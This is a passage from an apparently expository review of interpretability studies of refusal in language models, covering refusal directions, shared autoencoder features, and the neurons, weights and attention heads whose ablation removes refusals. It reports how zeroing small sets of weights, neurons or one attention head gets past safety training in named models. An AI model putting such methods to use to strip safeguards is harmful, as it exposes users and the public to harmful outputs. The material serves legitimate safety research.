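They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The researchers found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition, both with one another and with the direction found by subtraction. Each additional direction had a weaker effect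 than the last, but ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, which suggests that they capture different contributions to refusal. Combining subtraction directions from different layers did not increase the effect.

This is good evidence against a unique refusal direction, but weaker evidence that models ordinarily use all the alternatives. The search aimed for the same target answers each time, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge may have limited its ability to find distinct mechanisms. It also selected directions for their effect, and Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways showed that such searches can exploit pathways a model never uses on real prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that text in the prompt can change the activity along one of their independent directions. However, they used text that a computer had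 optimised to do this, and ordinary requests may not have the same effect.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues put all harmful requests into one group and did not study refusals with other causes. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion weights. Six kinds involve safety or content policy, such as refusals to write hate speech or help with crimes. Four cover requests that the model lacks the ability or information to fulfil. The last is over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

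In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees). Directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had similarities of about 0.95 or more, so sampling does not explain the differences. The directions for harm-related kinds were much closer to one another, mostly between 0.65 and 0.92, with hate speech and crime at the top of that range. The directions for over-refusal and for refusals of incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06.

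A similarity of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common core than it may seem, partly because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the average for the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and the harmless pool were mutually perpendicular and equally long, the two resulting directions would have a similarity of exactly 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal were unrelated. Chance similarities can also be high at the token just before the reply. In four other models, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that activity there varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In three of those models, the similarity between unrelated directions would exceed a threshold of 0.41 to 0.51, depending on the model, about one time in twenty. The similarities above 0.8 among harm-related refusals are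 harder to explain by the shared pool or by chance.

Although the directions differ, adding any of them had a similar effect, making the models refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. However, much of the similarity comes from settings at which the models refused almost everything, which leaves little room for the directions' effects to differ. At a moderate strength in Gemma, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse 91–99% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. The safety directions led to near-total refusal at lower strengths than the directions for missing abilities or information.

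Ablation separated the directions more clearly. In Gemma, ablating the direction for any one kind of refusal changed at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed test set. In the main results, ablating a direction that draws on all 11 kinds changed 70–87% across the three models, which Joad and colleagues take as a sign of a shared core. But their appendix gives averages of only 35–46% for evenly mixed samples, and the higher figures match the best of several alternatives. A shared component probably exists, but how much of refusal it accounts for depends heavily on the prompts used to estimate it.

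The directions also affected how the model refused. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's own nature or limits. With the hate-speech direction, 72% of refusals cited safety or ethics. To test whether the prompts' topics alone explained this, they rewrote the prompts used to find some of the directions, keeping the topic but changing the likely reason for refusing. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited limited abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewrites had no measurable effect.

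### Features shared between refusals

Joad and colleagues explain the combination of different directions and similar effects with features from sparse autoencoders. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains, a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a hypothesis called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break activations down into such features. It approximates each residual-stream vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

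$$h \approx \sum_{j} z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. A common training objective is to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\hat h$ is the approximation. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

The dictionaries for Gemma have 16,384 features per layer. Joad and colleagues ranked these by the difference between the share of refused harmful prompts and the share of answered harmless prompts on which each was active. They then listed the top 1,000 features for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, or 72–76% of the features that appeared in any list. Other features appeared in only one or a few lists and tended to match particular topics or styles,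 such as legal disclaimers.

On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of mostly the same features, so adding any of them activates the shared core. Adding a mixture of just the ten top-ranked features for one kind of refusal also made the models refuse more, while random features had a much weaker effect. The overlap figure may be too high, because a list of 1,000 features may include many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports an average of about 91 active features per vector, using a dictionary of the same size for Gemma's layer 20.

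A single label can also make a feature's meaning seem more fixed than it is. GPT-4 labelled one feature as requests for harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported media formats when given examples from only one. Many heads and neurons can write to a feature's direction, as they can to the refusal direction, so a small shared core of features would not imply a small set of components.

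### Contradiction or refinement?

Neither study refutes the claim that ablating or adding one direction can change refusal across many harmful requests. Wollschläger and colleagues found more such directions, and Joad and colleagues found that the harm-related ones resemble one another. The studies do refute the stronger claim that the direction is unique and accounts for every kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues' weak ablation results in Gemma do not overturn the original finding, because a different estimation method might still find an effective direction. Arditi and colleagues chose theirs from many candidates, using prompts from several datasets.

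Ablating one direction can also have a large effect when several independent directions control refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the total of three signals exceeds 5, and a harmful request produces a 2 on each, for a total of 6. Removing any one signal leaves 4, so the model complies. Adding 6 to any one of them on a harmless prompt makes it refuse. An experimenter who knew about only one signal could conclude that it alone controlled refusal. Directions in real models are less evenly matched, since Wollschläger and colleagues' later directions had weaker effects, but the example explains how both sets of results can hold.

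A single direction may also describe some refusals better than others. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts the principal components (perpendicular directions, ranked by how much variation each captures) needed to describe 80% of the variation in a model's activity. Over-refusals required substantially more than refusals of harmful requests.

### The first words and the rest of the answer

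Refusals often begin with the same few words, which may help explain why a single direction can have such a large effect on them. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the refusal direction in a one-billion-weight OLMo-2 model to how training taught it the first token of a refusal. Repetitive openings concentrated the changes from training in a few dimensions, while varied openings could spread them out and make refusals harder to remove. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks down the direction that separates a small model's refusals from its wrong answers. Only one feature accounted for the direction's causal effect, and it promotes the opening word "As", as in "As an AI". The refusals in that study were not responses to harmful requests, so the finding may not apply to refusals that are.

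If a direction mainly controls how an answer starts, changing it may not change the rest of the answer. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied models that accept spoken requests. Their measure of refusal, the margin, is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to begin with a typical refusal opener, such as "I'm", than with a compliant one, such as "Sure". They then ablated a direction at a single layer and used an automated classifier to judge the full answers.

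| Model | Margin before ablation | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The margins fell by similar amounts, but the answers changed very differently. Different initial margins may explain part of this. Subtracting the change from the initial margin leaves Qwen2.5-Omni close to zero, where the two kinds of opener are about equally likely. It leaves Ultravox at about 5.4, where refusal openers are still more than 200 times as likely. These estimates are rough because Foo and Lee measured the initial margins and the changes in separate runs. Initial margins also can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation puts DeSTA2.5 at about 2.2, well below Ultravox, yet none of its refusals became harmful answers.

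The size of the shift also depended on the comparison prompts. Foo and Lee's harmless prompts followed templates, while the harmful ones were natural commands. When they recomputed the direction for Qwen2.5-Omni with naturally worded harmless prompts, the change in margin shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. The form of the prompts may therefore explain part of the original effect. Foo and Lee conclude that their experiments show where the margin depends on the direction, not where the model computes refusal.

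Khindkar and Povarova studied answers that are neither clear refusals nor compliance. They ablated 250 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, rather than a direction, choosing one set for harmful requests and another for questions about the model's hidden instructions. A language model then sorted the answers into formal refusals, deflections (which change the subject or the framing without openly refusing) and answers that were neither.

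| Type of prompt | Features | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | intact | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Hidden instructions | ablated | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Harmful request | intact | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful request | ablated | 70% | 5% | 25% |

Most of the lost refusals to questions about hidden instructions became deflections. Refusals, counted by phrase search, fell from 100% to 35%, but the model disclosed little more than before. For harmful requests, most of the lost refusals instead fell into the "neither" category, which can include partial answers and discussions of risk as well as compliance. At layer 31, deflections made up a larger share, with 15% of answers classed as deflection and 10% as neither. Each group had only 20 prompts, so 5% is a single answer.

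Khindkar and Povarova also added the harmful-request direction while the model answered ten questions about its hidden instructions. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but in cases it would have declined anyway, it now cited harm and illegality instead of describing itself as a language model. Safety-related phrases rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, whereas random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.1 and 2.2. The phrases counted included stock refusals such as "I cannot provide", so some of the increase reflects more formulaic wording.

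## How few neurons or weights does refusal depend on?

Many components can write to a refusal direction, so finding the direction does not show how many neurons or weights refusal requires. Other researchers have tried to count them directly. Their estimates range from a few per cent of the model down to 50 neurons, or even one. The smallest estimates are the strongest evidence for the view that a few fixed components handle harmful requests, but the studies counted different things and measured different effects.

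### Three per cent of the weights

Wei and colleagues published an early estimate in 2024 for the 7- and 13-billion-weight chat versions of Llama-2. They use the word "neuron" for a single weight. They ranked the weights with SNIP on 420 harmful instructions paired with refusals, excluded those most important for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining safety weights to zero.

Removing less than 3% of the weights nearly eliminated refusals on 100 other harmful instructions. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the intact 7-billion-weight model. Guessing would score roughly 0.375, because three of the tests offer two options and three offer about four, so a fall to 0.50 would erase nearly 40% of the model's advantage over guessing. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so some of the answers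 they counted may have been poor rather than harmful.

When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without the subtraction, the model again stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. The 3% therefore leaves out weights that refusals and ordinary tasks both need.

Three percent of a model this size is about 200 million weights. The search could not have found them all in one place, because it ranked weights within each row of each matrix and took the same percentage from every row, in every layer, before the subtraction. Wei and colleagues got a similar result when they counted directions in each matrix's output instead of weights. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions, or 2.5%, was enough, but each of those directions draws on all the weights in its matrix.

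### Five per cent of the neurons

Chen and colleagues ranked the feed-forward neurons in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B by how much preference learning on harmlessness data changed their activity. They measured this change over about 40,000 tokens of answers to 200 prompts. They then copied the top-ranked neurons' activity from the safety-trained model into the version trained only on example answers. A separate model scored the answers for harm, with lower scores for safer answers.

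Patching more neurons gradually improved safety. With 20,000 neurons patched, the models were nearly as safe as the safety-trained ones. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect, and the benefit of patching 20,000 neurons fell quickly when they came from further down the ranking. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the version of the study published at NeurIPS in 2025, summarises the result as about 5% of neurons restoring over 90% of safety performance.

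That percentage depends on how one calculates it. On Beavertails, a set of harmful questions, patching moved Gemma's score from −8.2 to −12.6, and full safety training moved it to −13.6. The patched score is 93% of the fully trained score, but patching produced only 81% of the improvement. Calculated as a share of the improvement, the 2024 results look like this:

| Model | Neurons patched | Improvement recovered on Beavertails | Improvement recovered on HarmBench |
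|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.7% | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma-7B | 2.9% | 81% | 71% |

A small share of the neurons still accounted for most of the effect of safety training in a stricter test on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests that played no part in selecting them. Retraining with five different random seeds produced nearly the same neurons each time, with overlaps above 95%.

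However, Chen and colleagues' training method limited what their search could find. It only rescales the activity of feed-forward neurons, so whatever the models learned had to pass through those neurons, and a mechanism in the attention heads had little chance to develop. They say they do not know how their results would change with ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights.

It is also unclear what the neurons do. Chen and colleagues checked which words the top neurons in Llama-2 promote and found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. The set of neurons had no sharp boundary. Only 876 of Llama-2's neurons had a change score above 0.1, but recovering most of the effect took about 20,000.

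Chen and colleagues' results on helpfulness raise more doubt about whether these neurons are specific to safety. They repeated the search after training the models to be helpful instead of harmless, and about 15,000 neurons appeared in both sets. They then patched only the shared neurons. In Llama-2, copying activity from the helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points and its harm score by 9.7. Copying in the opposite direction lowered the harm score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. The other two models showed the same pattern.

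Chen and colleagues suggest that this could explain the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that can accompany safety training, because safety and helpfulness use the same neurons but require them to activate differently. In Llama-2, the neuron rankings for reasoning and for extracting information from text were much less similar to the safety ranking than the helpfulness ranking was. But if three quarters of a 20,000-neuron set also control helpfulness, a developer could not freeze or edit that set without affecting much more than refusals.

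### Half a per cent of the rows and columns

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, searched the attention modules as well as the feed-forward blocks. Their "neuron" is a single row or column of any weight matrix. They select a row or column $N$ if setting it to zero changes the layer's output $h$ by at least a threshold $\epsilon$ on every harmful query $x$ in a sample:

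$$\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x) \rVert_2 \ge \epsilon \quad \text{for all } x$$

Here $h_{\setminus N}$ is the output without $N$. The formula involves no refusals, so the search needs no example answers.

Zeroing about 0.5% of the rows and columns raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-chat failed to refuse from 4% to 87%, whereas zeroing the same number of random ones raised it only to 6%. In two other chat models, the share rose from 19% to 83% (Llama-3-8B) and from 37% to 87% (Mistral-7B). Like Wei and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues judged the answers by keywords, which can count garbled text as a failure to refuse. Garbled text is unlikely to explain these results, because Llama-2 could still write out coherent solutions to school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them fell only from 24.8% to 21.9%.

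In Llama-2-7B-chat, 77% of the selected rows and columns belong to attention modules, even though attention has fewer than half as many weights as the feed-forward blocks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that spotting a threat mainly requires understanding the request, which they attribute to attention. However, for feed-forward blocks, their fast version of the search calculates the change in the block's output, while for attention it estimates the change in how much attention each token receives. These scores have different scales, so the 77% may depend partly on the choice of threshold.

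Another weakness is that the search uses only harmful queries, so it cannot distinguish rows that matter specifically for those queries from rows that matter for all text. Zhao and colleagues later ran the same search on Wikipedia articles to find the neurons that process text in general, and these overlapped with the safety neurons. When they tried to protect a model by training only the safety neurons outside the overlap, there were too few to protect it completely. *Tripwire* (2026) similarly argues that earlier searches that rely on a trained classifier do not separate safety-specific neurons from generally important ones, and that they do not control the proportion of false selections.

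Zhao and colleagues also searched with harmful queries in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. The sets for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%, which might explain why safety training in one language often protects a model poorly in another. Some of the difference could be chance, because a row drops out of the set if it narrowly misses the threshold on a single query. Comparing the sets found with two different samples of English queries would show how much of the difference is chance.

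Training only the selected neurons can also teach a model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B, before any chat training, using 50 examples of refusals. Harmful answers fell from 99% to 5% across four kinds of test. They compared this with another defence but not with training the same number of random neurons. Since training very few parameters can teach a model to refuse, the result does not show that these neurons were special.

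### Fifty neurons, and what they control

Two papers from 2026 report much smaller numbers. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) reports that disabling 0.1% of feed-forward neurons more than halved refusals in six of eight chat models. In the Llama models, however, a score for the answers' harmfulness rose by only 6% on average. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that in seven models, any one of several neurons can determine on its own whether the model refuses.

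A study by Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looks more closely at what such a small set controls. Like Eswar and colleagues, they measured the model's leaning towards refusal by how far typical first words of a refusal outscore those of a compliant answer, which they call the gap. They then ran each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once with small changes that make the alarming words harder for the model to recognise. Each neuron's importance is

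$$I_n = c_n \, (\tilde a_n - a_n)$$

where $a_n$ and $\tilde a_n$ are its activations on the original and altered prompts, and $c_n$ is the amount by which one unit of its activity directly raises the gap. For example, if $c_n$ is 0.3 and the activation falls from 4 to 1, the neuron accounts for a drop of 0.9 in the gap.

In Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues ranked all 350,208 feed-forward neurons on 16 harmful prompts and kept the top 50, or 0.014%. All 50 were in the last seven of the model's 36 layers. Zeroing them reduced the gap by 64%, while zeroing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 harmful prompts not used to select the neurons, the reduction was 57%. Copying the neurons' activity from harmful prompts into runs on six harmless ones made the model refuse all six.

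Liu and colleagues then zeroed the 50 neurons and read the model's answers to 520 harmful prompts. The format changed in 80% of the answers, but the model hardly ever complied. In 296 cases, the model replaced a stock refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a warning that the act was illegal and unethical, usually with a discussion of the legal consequences. Another 96 answers became hedged or unclear. Only three contained harmful content, and all three included disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control the form of a refusal, not whether the model refuses. The model still gave the warnings even with 500 neurons zeroed.

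The way they measured refusal helps explain this. The gap compares only two groups of first words, and a warning such as "This is illegal" starts with neither, so the search was likely to find neurons that promote particular openings. When Liu and colleagues replaced the refusal word in their measure with an entirely different one, only 30% of the selected neurons stayed the same.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. In a smaller test on the same model, zeroing 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance, and zeroing 1,000 turned all 14. This test limited answers to 60 tokens and classified them only as refusing or complying, so an answer that began with a warning might have counted as compliance, which could explain the different result. The larger test is the better guide because it used whole categories of response and far more prompts, but the discrepancy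 leaves some doubt.

The set was not the same for every kind of harm either. A search using only prompts about suicide found a set that shared 66% of its neurons with the general set but lacked the general set's most important neuron. When Liu and colleagues zeroed the general set and tested 17 prompts about suicide, seven answers changed from unclear to clear refusals. They think some of the 50 neurons normally soften the model's phrasing.

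Not all models concentrate the signal in this way. Zeroing the top 50 neurons reduced the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. On Llama models, gradient-based searches found more effective neurons than Liu and colleagues' own method did. Palo Alto Networks, where all three researchers work, says in a blog post that refusal "does not live in a robust, distributed defense". The experiments on Qwen3-4B suggest something closer to the opposite, because removing the superficial stock phrases exposed a more robust and more widely distributed tendency not to help.

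### Why a small set may only pass on a decision

Even if changing a few neurons did reverse the decision itself, the rest of the network might still do most of the computation behind it. For example, 1,000 neurons might each add 0.01 to a signal when they detect some sign of harm, and one later neuron might trigger a refusal if the total exceeds 5. Zeroing the later neuron would stop every refusal. If all 1,000 of the others were active, zeroing any one of them would reduce the total from 10 to 9.99, and the model would still refuse. An experimenter who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that refusal depends on a single neuron, even though that neuron's output depends on the other 1,000.

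Two findings suggest that real models have something like this structure. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of Llama-2's 1,024 attention heads. For more than half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Information about harm is therefore widely available in the model, even if only a few components turn it into a refusal. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after chat training and found that all the weight changes large enough to stand out were in the attention modules, and none involved the 50 neurons they had identified. They infer that these neurons existed before chat training, which changed the attention modules to send refusal signals through them.

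The number of components an experiment finds also depends on the type of intervention. Suppose a final component produces a refusal only if two earlier ones are both active. Disrupting any of the three prevents the refusal, so disruption can reveal them all. But if the experimenter copies in activity from a run that ended in refusal, one component at a time, only the final component produces a refusal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this asymmetry for circuits in general. Liu and colleagues made the model refuse harmless prompts by patching 50 late neurons, so they may have found only the end of the process.

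Different small sets of neurons can also have the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this on two-step factual questions in three small models. One question, for example, requires going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the activity of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer "Simba" to the correct answer, "Scar". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Depending on the question and the model, between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 neurons worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

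*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that if two sets of connections with little overlap contribute almost the same amount to the output, each can preserve the model's accuracy on a task. The theorem does not show how often trained models contain such pairs. Where they exist, a search that stops at the first effective set will miss the other.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how zeroing can mislead. In a multiple-choice test about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons were active at nearly the same level on every question, so the model depended on their activity even though it carried no detectable information about the particular question.

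The same could be true of some of the components that Wei et al. and Zhao et al. found, since both groups set weights to zero and used random components as the control. This problem is less likely to affect the results of Chen et al. and Liu et al., who transferred normal activity from one run to another. The transfer changed the model's behaviour, so the neurons must have carried information that differed between the runs.

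### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Training may also determine how much refusal depends on a small set of neurons. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse while the 8,000 neurons that contributed most to refusal were switched off. At each training step, they also switched off a random 15% of the remaining neuron activations to prevent the model from relying on another small set. After training, they turned all the neurons back on.

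In the harshest test, which disabled safety-related neurons, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 requests. The number was 245 after ordinary preference training for safety and nine after the new training, which specifically forced refusal to spread. The new training did not reduce Qwen's accuracy on standard tests. For Llama-3.2-3B, the corresponding numbers of harmful answers were 176, 22 and seven, so most of its improvement came from ordinary safety training, whereas Qwen needed the new training.

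## Do particular attention heads or layers decide whether a model refuses?

Attention heads are the only components that can combine information from different words in a prompt, such as "blow up" and "house". Unlike feed-forward neurons, they are few enough to test individually, and there are even fewer layers. If a fixed part of the network determines whether the model refuses, it should be easiest to find among the heads or layers.

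### One head, or a run of layers

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, made the boldest claim about single heads. They disabled a head either by shrinking its output almost to zero or by flattening its attention so that it weights every token it can see equally. A flattened head still writes to the residual stream, but its output is an average over those tokens instead of the information it would normally pick out.

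For each harmful request $q$, they scored each head $h$ by how much disabling it changed the model's next-token probabilities:

$$\text{score}(q, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q) \,\|\, p_{-h}(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $p_{-h}$ is the distribution with the head disabled. The score doesn't show which way the probabilities moved. Zhou and colleagues assume that a large change is a move away from refusal, since the intact model would have refused.

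Flattening the top-scoring head raised the average rate of harmful answers from 4% to 64% in the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B, which also derives from Llama-2. The edit changes one matrix in the head, with about half a million weights, or less than 0.01% of the model. In this test the chosen head could differ between requests. A second search looked for heads that affected a whole set of harmful requests, and flattening one fixed head had almost as large an effect, raising the rate in Llama-2 by 63 percentage points on one dataset and 58 on another. Flattening most of the other heads did almost nothing, so the effect depends on which head is flattened.

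The results were very different when Zhou and colleagues repeated the dataset-wide search with shrinking. Disabling up to five heads raised the rate by at most three points, and the top-ten list shared hardly any heads with the earlier one. So the evidence that one head can control refusal comes from disrupting a head's attention to the prompt, not from removing its output. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model has redundant parameters, so a head's influence may persist after its removal. This explanation fits their results when they chose heads separately for each request. Shrinking one head raised the rate by only 7 and 3 points on the two datasets, but shrinking three raised it by 32 and 41.

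In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) similarly report that a short run of consecutive middle layers is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. They first compared the vectors that different prompts produce at each layer, then set the run's boundaries by rescaling weights and observing over-refusal. Keeping these layers fixed during further training preserved much of the model's safety. In the terms that Li and colleagues proposed for safety regions, this tests reliability, but it does not show whether another search would select the same layers.

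*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeated the vector comparison in three models with seven or eight billion weights, measuring cosine similarity at every layer between pairs of normal prompts and between normal and malicious prompts. The two similarity curves are close together in the early layers, separate rapidly from the middle layers, and then level off. This shows where the difference becomes visible, but not which layers refusal depends on. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a difference that one layer introduces can remain visible in all later layers. The model could also distinguish many other kinds of content in the middle layers.

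Other searches have found relevant heads elsewhere. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) finds that the most influential refusal heads are concentrated in the lower layers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies a small fraction of heads in reasoning models that work against refusal. Besides listing influential heads, we therefore need to know what each does and how they affect one another.

### A gate and its amplifiers

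Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, proposes such an account. It starts from the observation that a model can represent a topic as sensitive and still respond in several different ways, so something has to connect detection to a response. In Frank's account, the connection has three steps:

1. By the middle of the network, the residual stream carries a signal that the prompt is sensitive.
2. A head at an intermediate layer, the gate, attends to the sensitive word and writes a signal of its own.
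3. Several later heads, the amplifiers, strengthen the push towards refusal. They attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so they seem to depend on what earlier components have written rather than on the sensitive word itself.

In Qwen3-8B, the detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16, the gate is at layer 17, and the main amplifiers are at layers 22 and 23.

The gate was hard to find with direct attribution, a common way to search for important heads. This method calculates how strongly a head's output to the residual stream would favour refusal words over the start of a normal answer on its own. It ignores any effect the head has through later components. In Qwen3-8B, the gate supplied less than 1% of the direct signal and ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads.

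Such a head could still matter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a gate head adds 0.02 directly to a refusal score, and five later heads each add 0.5 when the gate is active but only 0.4 when it is not. The gate directly contributes 0.8% of the total score of 2.52, but removing it lowers the score to 2.0, a drop of about 21%. Direct attribution would miss nearly all of this drop because it counts only the 0.02 that the gate adds itself.

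Frank therefore ran further tests on pairs of prompts, each made up of a sensitive prompt and a harmless control with matching wording. For each pair, Frank took the beginning of the model's answer to the control and measured how unlikely the model was to produce that text after each prompt. If $\ell(s)$ is the average negative log-probability per token after the sensitive prompt, and $\ell(c)$ the same after the control, the gap is $G = \ell(s) - \ell(c)$. A large gap means that the sensitive prompt makes the model much less likely to give an ordinary answer.

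A first round of interventions on this measure reduced the field to ten heads. Frank then swapped each head's activity between the two prompts and calculated

$$N_h = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{G}, \qquad S_h = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{G}$$

where $h \leftarrow c$ means that head $h$ receives its activity from the control prompt. $N_h$ is the share of the gap that disappears when the head behaves as if the prompt were harmless. $S_h$ is the share that appears when the head alone behaves as if the prompt were sensitive. A head that merely amplifies should have a noticeable $N_h$ but little $S_h$, because it has nothing to amplify on a harmless prompt. The gate had the strongest combination of the two.

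The last test zeroed the gate and measured what the later heads then contributed directly to refusal.

| Model | Gate's layer | $N_h$ | $S_h$ | Later heads weakened | Later heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Removing the gate weakened most of the later heads, as the account predicts. In a smaller check on Qwen, zeroing the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by an average of 10.5%, while zeroing random heads at similar depths reduced them by an average of 3.9% and at most 7.7%. But in every model, one of the later heads contributed more after the gate was removed. In Phi, it was the head Frank identifies as the top amplifier. This pattern would occur if other heads compensated for the missing gate, but Frank did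 not test for that directly.

The effects are also small. In Qwen, replacing the gate's activity closes only about a hundredth of the gap, leaving nearly all of the model's tendency to refuse. Frank calls the gate "an upstream trigger, not a self-contained refusal mechanism". Frank also screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion weights, and found candidate heads whose $N_h$ was between 1.0% and 4.7%, but did not run the zeroing test on them. Across four pairs of smaller and larger models, one single-head intervention always had a weaker effect in the larger model.

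The Qwen results may also be weak evidence about how models handle harmful requests. The prompts concerned Chinese politics, and the intact model openly refused only 9 of 120. Frank tested refusal of harmful requests separately, on Phi-4-mini, and the people who judged the answers did not know which heads had been altered.

| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 32 of 33 |
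| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |

Ten heads are only about 1% of Phi's 768, so this result supports the idea that a small set of heads can control refusal, but counts against the idea that one head or one layer does. The test did not include ten random heads from the same layers for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was specific to the chosen heads. In Gemma, altering a whole group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, even though the internal tests had found a gate there too.

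### From a suspicious word to a refusal

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, divide the work in a similar way but define the parts differently. They use pairs of prompts that differ by a single word, like the house and the balloon. A detection head is one whose attention, at the last token of the prompt, shifts towards the differing word when that word makes the request harmful:

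$$D_h = \text{average over pairs of } \big(A_h^{\text{harm}} - A_h^{\text{neutral}}\big)$$

$A_h$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the differing word. A refusal head is one that writes strongly along the refusal direction while the model refuses. Safety neurons are feed-forward neurons that write along the same direction. In most of their experiments, Chu and colleagues select the top 3% of heads of each type, or about 31 in a model with 1,024 heads.

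Removing the detection heads reduced the refusal heads' contribution, while removing random heads barely affected it. This doesn't show whether the refusal heads use the detection heads' output or the two groups merely do related work. To test this, Chu and colleagues took the detection heads' output from the neutral prompt and inserted it into the run on the harmful prompt, changing nothing else that came before, and then did the reverse. They report how much of the normal difference in the refusal heads' contribution between the two prompts each swap accounts for.

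| Model | Neutral output in harmful run | Harmful output in neutral run |
|---|---|---|
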